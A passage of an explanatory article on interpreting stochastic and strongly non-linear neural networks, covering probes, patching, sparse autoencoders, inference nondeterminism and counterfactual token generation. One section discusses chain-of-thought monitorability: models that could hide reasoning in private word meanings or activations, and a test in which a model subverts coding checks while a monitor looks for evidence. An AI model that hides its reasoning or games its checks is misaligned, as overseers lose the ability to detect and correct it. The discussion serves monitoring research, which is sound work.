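# Interpretability of Stochastic and Strongly Non-linear Neural Networks

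## What it takes to understand a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that multiplies, adds and transforms long lists of numbers. Most of those numbers are set by a training procedure, not by programmers, which adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The finished network often works very well without anybody knowing how, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out how it works. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define one branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can follow.

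Randomness and strong non-linearity could make that translation harder. A stochastic model uses random draws while it computes, so the same input can give different results. A step is non-linear if its response to a sum of inputs is not the sum of its responses to each. Every useful network has some non-linear steps, but certain designs rely on them much more. These designs store information in tangled codes, or pass it through long chains of non-linear steps that leave nothing a person could read. A model can have either property without the other.

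### A network small enough to check by hand

The building block of a network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, build a two-layer network from such units. It computes exclusive or (XOR), the logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

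$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

(The book puts a ReLU on the output too, which changes nothing for these four inputs.)

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Sums before ReLU | $(h_1, h_2)$ | Output $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0, −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | (2, 1) | 0 |

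The values $h_1$ and $h_2$ are activations, the numbers a network computes internally for a given input. The ReLU changes only one cell of the table, from −1 to 0. Without it, the output would be $(x_1 + x_2) - 2(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which simplifies to $2 - x_1 - x_2$, a single weighted sum that one layer could compute alone. For the input (0, 0), this sum gives 2 instead of the correct 0.

The same thing happens at any size. If one layer computes $W_1x + b_1$ and the next applies $W_2$ and $b_2$ to the result, then

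$$W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2),$$

which is one matrix and one bias. A hundred linear layers collapse in the same way. Nor would better weights rescue the linear version of XOR. Mukund (2026) gives a short proof in lecture slides: suppose the output were $ux_1 + vx_2 + b$. With $x_2 = 0$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 has to raise the output, so $u$ is positive. With $x_2 = 1$, the same change has to lower it, so $u$ is negative. No number is both. A network that can do even this much needs a non-linear step somewhere, so designers can only choose how much non-linearity to use and of what kind.

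ReLU non-linearity is fairly simple. Write $s$ for $x_1 + x_2$ and let the inputs take any value. When $s$ is below 0, both hidden units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only $h_1$ is on and the output is $s$. Above 1, both are on and the output is $2 - s$. The network is thus a different linear model in each region. More generally, *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), course notes from the University of Notre Dame, cites a 2018 theorem by Arora and colleagues that feedforward ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions.

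The network is harder to understand because a weight no longer has one meaning. Raising $x_1$ does nothing in the lowest region, raises the output in the middle one and lowers it in the top one. Three regions are easy to list, but a layer of 100 ReLU units has $2^{100}$ conceivable on-off patterns, about $10^{30}$. A given set of weights may rule out many of them, but too many remain to examine one at a time. Networks with smooth activation functions have no sharp borders between regions, and their response to an input changes gradually across the input space.

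### Tokens, random draws and chains of thought

A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A draw below 0.44 gives "all", a draw between 0.44 and 0.77 gives "the", and so on. The program then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer version.

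Because each token becomes part of the next input, one draw can change everything after it. If the draw gives "all", the most likely next token is "the", with probability 0.77. Drawing "your" instead would give different probabilities for the next token, and perhaps a different sentence. Anyone who keeps the seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) can in principle repeat the same sequence of draws.

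Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning text, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's computation can depend on this text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token's activations up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, but information can return to the bottom of the stack only when the model writes a token, which becomes input to the next pass. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can perform in one pass must therefore go through the text at some point.

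People may still be unable to read a model's chain of thought, because the model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words as humans do, because they learned from human writing, but warn that further training could make this less true. The text is also incomplete. If a task is easy enough for the model to finish within its layers, the reasoning that matters can stay in the activations while the chain of thought looks harmless.

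### Four tools for looking inside

To look beyond the text, researchers work with the activations directly. Much of this work treats a feature, an interpretable property that the network encodes, as a direction in activation space, so that a weighted sum of the activations gives the feature's strength. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally store information this way. The four standard tools depend on this hypothesis to different degrees.

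A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information from activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Probes are usually linear, and a linear probe finds only what a weighted sum can separate. For the XOR network, a linear probe would fail on the raw inputs, by Mukund's proof, but would succeed on $h_1$ and $h_2$. Researchers can train a probe on saved activations without reproducing any run, but the information must lie in the same direction from one run to the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that probes detect correlations, so the information they find may have no effect on the output.

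Activation patching tests an activation's effect by replacing it with the corresponding activation from another run and observing what changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) applied this to a transformer that classifies sounds. While it processed a recording of rain, they replaced an activation in the first block of layers with one saved from a run on a vacuum cleaner recording. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the classification flipped. Patching doesn't assume linearity, since it runs the real network. But the patched and unpatched runs must differ only in the patch. If the model makes new random draws in each run, a change in output may come from the draws.

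Patching every component in turn is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates each effect from the slope of the output at the starting point. This again assumes linearity. In the XOR network, at the input (0.2, 0), the output is 0.2 and rises one for one with $x_1$. A straight-line estimate for raising $x_1$ to 1.8 predicts an output of 1.8. The actual output is 0.2, because the input has crossed a border and the slope has reversed.

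Single units in large networks often respond to several unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to unmix them. It turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$ and then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1,$$

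where the left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises strong activity across many features. Rebuilding is a linear step, so the tool presupposes that activations are sums of feature directions. It needs no repeated runs, only a large and representative sample of activations. Cirillo and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees that the concept an auditor cares about will turn up among the features.

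The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to activations from an intermediate layer, as if the computation had stopped there. In an example from a Northeastern University course, the top prediction for "Miles Davis plays the ___" changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" to "trumpet" across successive layers. The lens needs only one run, though a second run of a stochastic model might show a different sequence. It makes the strong assumption that the output layer's fixed linear map can decode intermediate layers, though it was never trained to do so.

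It is not settled how much that assumption hurts. Anthropic introduced the J-Lens as a replacement, arguing that early layers use different coordinates from the final one. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, compared the two lenses on small, old GPT-2 models and found that the original lens did better at all 11 layers of one and 22 of 23 layers of another. This result may not carry over to the much larger models people now want to inspect.

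### What "understanding" might mean

Researchers using these tools can have different goals. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) distinguishes three such goals. Variable transparency is whether people can understand the intermediate states of a computation. Algorithmic transparency is whether they can use those states to reconstruct how each state led to the next and then to the output. Monitorability is whether an observer can infer properties of a model's behaviour from what it exposes, such as its chain of thought.

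The XOR network has variable transparency on its four logical inputs, because $h_1$ is the number of inputs that are on and $h_2$ is 1 only if both are. It also has algorithmic transparency, because the procedure is to count the inputs that are on and subtract two if both are. A larger system can have variable transparency without algorithmic transparency, just as a beginner may be able to read every position in the record of a chess game and still have no idea why either player moved as they did. There can also be long stretches of computation between readable states. Opaque serial depth measures the longest such stretch.

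*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. Monitorability requires only that, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part appears in a form the monitor can read. Researchers can therefore test it without examining the network's internals. Engels and colleagues describe one such test, in which a model gets a coding task that has no honest solution. If the model's code passes the checks anyway, the model must have subverted them, and the experimenters see whether a monitor can find evidence of that in the model's output. A good score shows that the monitor works on cases like those in the test, but reveals little about how the model computes anything.

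### A linear model can be unreadable too

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton was an early critic of equating "non-linear" with "uninterpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) finds that people mean several things when they call linear models interpretable, and that a model can meet one of these meanings without meeting the others. One is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The XOR network is simulatable because it has only nine weights and biases, but a linear model with 100,000 inputs is not, even though each step is trivial. Lipton concludes that a large enough linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

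Another meaning is decomposability, where each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model loses this when its inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered, because a weight is hard to interpret if its input is. Weights can mislead even when the inputs are readable. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity, so someone who read that weight by itself could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

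Linear models do keep one advantage on Lipton's account, which is that mathematicians can prove that their training converges to a unique solution. (Lipton calls this "algorithmic transparency", which is confusing, because Engels and colleagues use the same phrase for the process inside a finished model. Their sense is the one that matters for inspecting a model.)

The argument establishes that linearity is not enough for interpretability, and that some non-linear networks are easier to read than some linear models. But Lipton's comparisons set large or obscure linear models against small networks, so they do not rule out that non-linearity makes a model harder to understand. For the same size and inputs, a linear model still has the advantage that each weight has the same effect on the output whatever the input is. It is therefore reasonable to expect non-linearity to make understanding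 harder, other things being equal. How much harder is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the design and the kind of understanding one wants.

The same is true of randomness. Three questions remain about models that depend heavily on non-linearity or randomness. Are they harder to understand than ordinary networks, and if so, in what sense? How can researchers inspect them when the standard tools assume linear structure or repeatable runs? And can designers constrain an architecture in advance so that it can be audited, without losing more performance than developers will accept?

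## Where randomness enters a model and what it hides

Programmers can turn any stochastic model into a deterministic one by treating its random numbers as an extra input. Call all the numbers that the model draws during a run $e$. The output is then

$$y = f(x, e),$$

where $x$ is the ordinary input and $f$ is a fixed function. The same $x$ and the same $e$ always give the same $y$. Someone who has saved $e$, or the seed that produced it, can hold it constant, and what is left is a function of $x$ alone, which is an ordinary network. Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders work on it as well (or as badly) as on any other.

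Even picking a token fits this form. *Tutorial* (2016), a blog post on a training method called Gumbel-softmax, gives the formula

$$\text{sample} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logits} + \text{noise}}{\text{temperature}}\right).$$

Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to the candidate tokens, and softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Adding noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logits makes each token's chance of having the highest noisy score exactly equal to its probability. At a temperature close to 0, softmax gives nearly all the weight to the token with the highest noisy score. In the earlier example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.82 and −1.11, can serve as logits. If the noise is 0.2 for "all" and 1.0 for "the", the noisy scores are −0.62 and −0.11, so "the" is chosen (leaving the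 other tokens aside). Given the noise values, this calculation is deterministic.

Randomness prevents researchers from using an interpretability method only if nobody has the sampled noise values. Whether anyone has them depends on where the noise comes from.

| Where noise enters | What the model draws | What a replay needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled outputs | One number per token, to pick the token | The seed, or just the finished text |
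| Bayesian networks, which have a distribution for each weight | A value for each weight, $w = \mu + \sigma e$ | The seed |
| Variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a short noisy code and rebuild it | The code, $z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)e$ | The seed, or $z$ |
| Dropout left on at inference | A keep-or-drop bit for each unit | The seed, or a list of the dropped units |
| Noisy routing between experts (alternative blocks of layers) | Noise on each expert's score | The seed, or the choice of expert |
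| Noise layers that protect private inputs | Noise on an activation before it leaves the user's device | The seed, but keeping it undoes the protection |
| Sampling hardware | Voltages that fluctuate with physical noise | The outcomes themselves, since there is no seed |

Sampled outputs are the easiest case because the text records which tokens were chosen. Researchers can feed a finished answer back through the network and recover the activations at every token without knowing the random numbers used in sampling.

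Dropout normally switches off random units during training to discourage a network from relying too heavily on any of them. Some researchers leave it on afterwards to see how much the answers vary. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), for instance, uses it to detect inputs outside a specialised language model's field. A run of a large network can involve millions of these random draws, so storing the seed that generates them takes much less space than storing the draws. But the seed only reproduces them with the same generator and the same order of draws. If a researcher adds a measuring tool that uses one random number, every later draw shifts by one place and the replay no longer matches the original run.

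When routing is noisy, a log of the router's choices can be enough to replay a run without explaining why those choices were made. Suppose two experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, and noise makes the router choose the second. An auditor can rerun everything downstream from the logged choice, but also needs the two original scores to find out that the noise changed the choice.

Adding noise to protect privacy conflicts with auditing. If a phone adds noise $e$ to private data $x$ and sends $x + e$ to a server, anyone who knows $e$ can subtract it and read $x$. An auditor needs a log of $e$ to replay the run, so that log is as sensitive as the private data.

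### A bit that looks like a coin flip

To see the worst that missing noise can do, suppose a model has computed a bit $s$ that an auditor cares about, but stores $b = s \oplus r$, where $r$ is a fair coin flip and $\oplus$ is XOR.

| $s$ | $r$ | $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

$b$ is 1 half the time whether $s$ is 0 or 1, so no analysis of $b$ alone can predict $s$ better than guessing, whatever the size of the probe or the number of runs. If the auditor also knows $r$, they can recover $s$ exactly, because $b \oplus r = s \oplus r \oplus r = s$.

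A linear probe on $b$ and $r$ would still fail, since recovering $s$ from them is the XOR problem again. The auditor could use a small non-linear probe, or keep $r$ constant by using the same seed for every run. With $r$ constant, $b$ equals either $s$ in every run or $1 - s$ in every run, so a linear probe on $b$ alone is enough.

There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a code like this. The model, like the auditor, cannot recover $s$ without $r$ or another copy of $s$, so one of these must reach any later layer that uses $s$. A complete record of the run therefore contains everything the auditor needs, but a partial record may not, for example if it includes the activations but omits the random weights or the dropout pattern.

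### Why averaging doesn't remove the noise

If nobody recorded the noise, running the model many times and averaging can't fully make up for the loss. In the XOR case, the average of $b$ is 0.5 whatever $s$ is, so it reveals nothing about $s$. Averaging also goes wrong in ordinary layers, but less severely.

Switching off the noise in a non-linear unit can give a different output from the unit's average output. One example is a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + e)$, where $e$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal odds. When $x$ is 0.5, half the runs give $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5) = 1.5$ and the other half give $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5) = 0$, so the mean output is 0.75. Setting $e$ to its average value of 0 gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5) = 0.5$.

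The slopes also differ. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the mean output is $(x + 1)/2$, which has a slope of 1/2, while the noise-free version has a slope of 1 at $x = 0.5$. A researcher who applied attribution patching to the noise-free version there would overestimate the effect of $x$ on the mean output by a factor of two.

This problem comes from randomness and non-linearity together. It doesn't occur in a linear step, because the average of $W(x + e)$ is $Wx$ as long as the noise $e$ averages to zero.

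The mean can also be a poor description of what the runs do. No run of this unit outputs 0.75. If the next layer checks whether the value is above 1, half the runs pass the check, while the mean fails it. Averaging the final outputs of many complete runs does give a true fact about the model's average behaviour. Averaging the activations halfway through and continuing from there describes a network that nobody runs. (Comparing runs that share the same noise avoids this.)

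### Randomness that nobody asked for

A language model at temperature zero always takes the most probable token and makes no random draws, so it ought to give the same answer to a prompt every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

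The underlying cause is rounding. Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits, which makes the order of additions matter. If a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab argued that language models' answers vary because the batch size changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests the batch contains. One user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is, even though no information passes from the other requests. A common explanation had been that the parallel cores in a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical bits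 on a GPU 1,000 times in a row.

In $y = f(x, e)$, the shape of the batch is part of $e$, and no seed controls it. An investigator who has the prompt, the weights and the seed could still get different text when trying to replay a harmful answer from a deployed model.

The lab fixed this by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but generating them was slower. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved attention step. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a serving program, later cut the overhead to about 34%.

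The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer forced its whole batch through the slower code, and throughput fell by 56%. *LLM-42* instead proposes generating text with the faster code, checking it with a fixed-shape computation, and rolling back whenever the two disagree.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast code. The system processes each prompt by itself, then pads every batch of ongoing answers to the same size (256 in their setup). It also ties the random-number generator to the request rather than to the request's place in the batch. The output then depends only on the prompt and the seed, even with sampling on, so logging the seed is again enough to reproduce it. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant code.

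To test reproducibility, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three models, both alone and in a batch, and all the answers matched. But they generated at most 8 tokens per prompt, so the test could have missed a late divergence like the one in the Feynman answers, which began at token 103. Their proof is therefore stronger evidence for the system than this test. The guarantee also covers only a fixed combination of hardware, software and number format, so replaying an old run may require old hardware.

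A model's answers can vary even when batch size is fixed. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia H100 with only one prompt in the batch and still got different answers. In one case, a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which reversed the order of two tokens. The variation disappeared when they disabled the default attention software. The 2025 claim that a language model's forward pass repeats exactly is therefore true of many setups but not all.

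Qi and colleagues found that with ordinary padded batching, answers agreed only 52.59% of the time when the other requests in the batch changed. Their method keeps the batch layout fixed for the requests that need protection, and one of its two versions increases latency by 0.5% to 0.8% over standard PyTorch batching. *Vosti* (2026) describes a more demanding approach, in which engineers verify the serving software mathematically before using it. It lists vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek among the production systems that already have some deterministic mode. Unplanned randomness in serving is starting to look like something developers can choose to avoid with more engineering work.

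Seeds also help auditors who suspect that a provider isn't running the model it advertises. *DiFR* (2025) has the auditor compare the provider's tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same seed. The seed nearly determines each next token, so even small changes to the model are detectable. The method distinguished a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, despite harmless rounding differences between machines.

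### Chips that make their own noise

Some hardware uses physical noise in place of a random-number generator. Its usual building block is the p-bit, a circuit that fluctuates between 0 and 1. Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) describes a p-bit whose voltage jumps at random between a high and a low level, with a control voltage that sets how much of the time it spends at each. Reading the output is like flipping a weighted coin, but the reads have to be far enough apart in time, or each will be correlated with the last.

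The noise in these circuits is the thermal noise of ordinary transistors, according to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026). That announcement introduced Z1, a chip with 269,568 p-bits that samples at over 50 MHz, with early access planned for 2027. An earlier prototype, described in *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023), used only eight analog cells on a circuit board.

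Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes a transformer-like language model designed for Z1. If a p-bit $v$ takes the values −1 and 1 and has neighbours $h_1, \dots, h_{16}$, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid h] = \tanh\Big(b_v + \sum_{j=1}^{16} J_j h_j\Big),$$

where $J_j$ is the strength of each connection, $b_v$ is a bias and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. This is exactly what a unit with a tanh activation function computes, so the chip can produce an activation by averaging repeated reads of one p-bit. The average of $N$ reads has a precision of up to

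$$k = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N - \log_2 \sigma$$

bits, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single read. Extropic assumes 32 reads per layer in its speed estimate. With $\sigma = 1$, that gives 2.5 bits, and each further bit takes four times as many reads.

Every activation in such a model is slightly random, so replaying a run exactly requires a record of the reads. If each p-bit on one chip delivered 50 million reads per second, the full record would grow by about 1.7 terabytes per second. Saving only the averages would produce far less data. But the design has 25 sampling layers in sequence and only 5 steps that read data back to the digital processor, so a log kept on that processor would miss most of the intermediate results. An auditor could instead study a simulated copy with a known seed, using the GPU simulators that Extropic offers. This would show how the model typically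 behaves, but it couldn't reproduce a particular run of the physical chip.

Some devices presented as probabilistic computers don't have this problem. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (Chao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that gets its random-looking numbers from a shift register, a deterministic digital circuit. Anyone who saved the register's starting state could in principle repeat the run. The paper leaves physical noise sources to future work.

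Even with real physical noise, whether the noise can easily be recorded separately from the computation depends on how the designers divide the work. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) concerns diffusion models, which start from random material and refine it step by step. It splits each step into a deterministic network evaluation on a GPU and a random draw by p-bits, so saving the result of each draw is enough to check every network evaluation. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) proposes a machine without this split. Noise from the surroundings acts on the machine continuously, and the connections between its parts do the job of the network. The proposal rests on calculations and digital simulations, but a physical version would have no natural point at which to record the noise separately.

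### Noise as a limit on capacity

Noise can also make a network easier to inspect, because it limits how much information a layer can pass on. A number without noise can carry a message in its distant decimal places, where nobody is likely to look. Noise overwrites those digits. For a coordinate with Gaussian noise, information theory puts the maximum at

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

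bits per use, where $S$ is the average power of the signal and $N$ is now the average power of the noise. A ratio of 3 allows $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 4 = 1$ bit, and a ratio of 15 allows 2 bits. A layer of 20 such coordinates at a ratio of 3 can therefore carry at most 20 bits on average, however the network encodes them.

This only works if something keeps the signal small. Otherwise training can multiply the activations by 1,000, which raises the power ratio a millionfold and makes the noise irrelevant. Variational autoencoders have a built-in brake. Their usual training objective includes a penalty of

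$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

for each coordinate of the code. The penalty grows when the mean $\mu$ moves away from 0 or the noise level $\sigma$ shrinks towards 0. It is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, in which case the coordinate is pure noise and carries nothing. Training thus leaves a coordinate empty unless it improves the reconstruction by more than its penalty.

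A short code isn't necessarily readable, though. The masked bit $b$ carries at most one bit, but it can't be read at all without $r$. Empirical results so far conflict on whether noise makes codes more readable in practice.

The most encouraging result is that adding random noise to networks' training inputs made their neurons fire rarely and specialise in features that vary a lot across the data (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023, *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*). The noise acted like three extra penalty terms in the training objective. Such a network should be easier to interpret, since fewer neurons are active at once.

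Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found in *What Causes Polysemanticity* that noise inside a network can strengthen polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated features. Some features in their models shared a neuron even though there were enough neurons for every feature. The standard explanation is that features have to share because the network has more features than neurons. In these models, the random starting weights put features on the same neuron by chance, and training with neural noise or certain penalties then strengthened the overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this work establishes the mechanism in stylised settings, although the effect also appears in trained models.

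Dropout shows why the two results needn't contradict each other. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, estimate that dropping a fraction $D$ of the neurons reduces a layer's capacity from $C$ to about $C(1 - D)$. To get information through despite the dropped neurons, the network needs redundancy, which means spreading each feature over several neurons. Dropout therefore reduces the information in the layer while making individual neurons harder to interpret.

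*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measured the effect of dropout on small networks that had to solve three logic puzzles at once. Dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to 50%, with the largest losses in the narrowest networks. The suggested reason is that redundant copies take up space, so the network drops its less important features. Accuracy also fell, so the simpler representation was partly a worse one. The paper calls these findings preliminary. Redundancy should affect probes and sparse autoencoders less than it affects the inspection of individual neurons, because both tools take weighted sums over the whole layer and can detect a feature spread across many neurons.

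## How to explain a model whose answers vary from run to run

A researcher who has the seed from a run can replay the run, check that the output matches the original, and then probe or patch activations as usual. This may be enough to investigate an incident that happened in one particular run, but the explanation may not hold for the next run.

The noisy unit from earlier, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + e)$, is an example. At $x = 0.5$, the output rises one for one with $x$ in a replay with $e = +1$, while small changes in $x$ have no effect in a replay with $e = -1$. Both results are correct for their own run, but neither matches the average slope of 1/2. To describe how the model behaves in general, researchers have to repeat the analysis over many seeds and report the spread of the results.

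### Comparing runs under the same noise

Many interpretability experiments compare a model with and without some intervention. For example, researchers might switch off a component to see whether the model refuses a request more or less often. If every run draws fresh noise, some of the difference between runs with and without the component is due to chance. Researchers can address this by running the model in pairs, with and without the intervention, and using the same noise for both runs in a pair.

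Let $A$ and $B$ be the outcomes with and without the intervention, $s^2$ the variance of one outcome (assumed to be the same in both groups) and $r$ the correlation between paired runs. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B) = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1 - r).$$

If a refusal counts as 1 and anything else as 0, a model that refuses half the time has $s^2 = 0.25$. With 100 runs per group and no pairing ($r = 0$), the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25 / 100}$, or 7.1 percentage points. With pairing and $r = 0.9$, it is 2.2 points. An effect of 5 points would be lost in the noise without pairing but fairly clear with it. Reaching a standard error of 2.2 points without pairing would take 1,000 runs per group.

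A correlation of 0.9 is a demanding requirement, though, because it means that only about 5 pairs in 100 end differently when both outcomes are equally likely.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, measured how much pairing reduces the number of samples needed. They compared different language models rather than one model with and without an intervention, but the statistics are the same. On computer science questions, comparing two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples for the same precision when the models shared their noise. For more similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, the reduction reached 75%. By the formula above, these reductions correspond to correlations of about 0.4 and 0.75. Very different models had almost no correlation, so pairing did not help.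 An intervention on one small component should give a reduction closer to that for similar models, since most of the model stays the same.

Pairing runs by giving them the same noise doesn't change the average difference between two groups, because each run still gets noise from the right distribution, but it can change other statistics, such as win rates. Suppose one model gives the better of two answers with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.5. With separate noise, the weaker model wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of head-to-head comparisons and the stronger one wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. With shared noise and a suitable sampler, the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins 10%. The gap is 10 points either way, but with three or more models the two methods can produce different rankings. In one experiment, Llama 8B tied for first place with its 8-bit copy under separate noise and came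 first alone under shared noise.

### What the model would have written

Running a language model twice with the same seed doesn't always give both runs the same noise. If someone changes the tenth token of an answer and restarts the random number generator from the same seed to sample the rest, the eleventh token gets the noise originally used for the first. Each position in the text has to keep the same noise in both runs.

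The Gumbel-max method does this by keeping the Gumbel noise for each position and always picking the token with the highest noisy score (logit plus noise). In the earlier example, "all" had a noisy score of −0.62 and "the" had −0.11, so the program chose "the". If an intervention raises the logit of "all" by 0.3, its noisy score becomes −0.32 and the program still picks "the". If the intervention raises the logit by 0.6, the score becomes −0.02 and the program picks "all".

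Running the changed model with fresh noise shows what it tends to write. Reusing the noise from the original run shows what that particular text would have been if the model had been different. Causal theorists call the first an intervention and the second a counterfactual.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the random-number generator at each token and rebuild the noise from it. This takes very little memory, whereas storing the noise itself would take one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position. They had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the new story differed from the original after a few words. With the stored noise, the next sentence was identical, but the story then diverged,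 with Lyra losing her crew and family and Maeve getting her lost love back.

The method can also reveal biases that don't show up in group averages. Chatzi and colleagues had the same model invent census records, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Men and women had equal median incomes in the original records, but most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male.

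#### When nobody stored the noise

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) reconstruct possible noise from a finished text. For each position, their algorithm draws the highest noisy score for the token that appeared, then a lower one for every other token. Subtracting the logits leaves noise values that would have produced exactly this text. Many sets of noise values would produce the same text, so one text has a distribution of counterfactuals.

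The researchers used this method to check whether supposedly precise edits to a model have side effects. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome. The researchers took 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia openings and computed what the edited model would have written with the same noise. A perfect edit would leave these texts unchanged, but about 10% to 15% of the text changed, even though this editing technique was the most precise of those they tested. On 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model moved it to Rome in only 54.6% of cases. It also changed other details. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

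These distances probably overstate the damage, because texts keep diverging after their first differing token. That token changes the input to every later step, so the same noise is applied to different logits. If the new version is also a word longer, all the noise after that point is matched to the wrong words. If two versions that have matched so far have a 99% chance of agreeing on each next token, they have a 37% chance of still matching after 100 tokens and less than a 1% chance after 500. One changed word early on can therefore produce a large distance even if the edit hardly affected the model. Pairing should help most with short answers and small interventions, because the correlation $r$ falls once the texts diverge.

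#### The answer depends on the sampler

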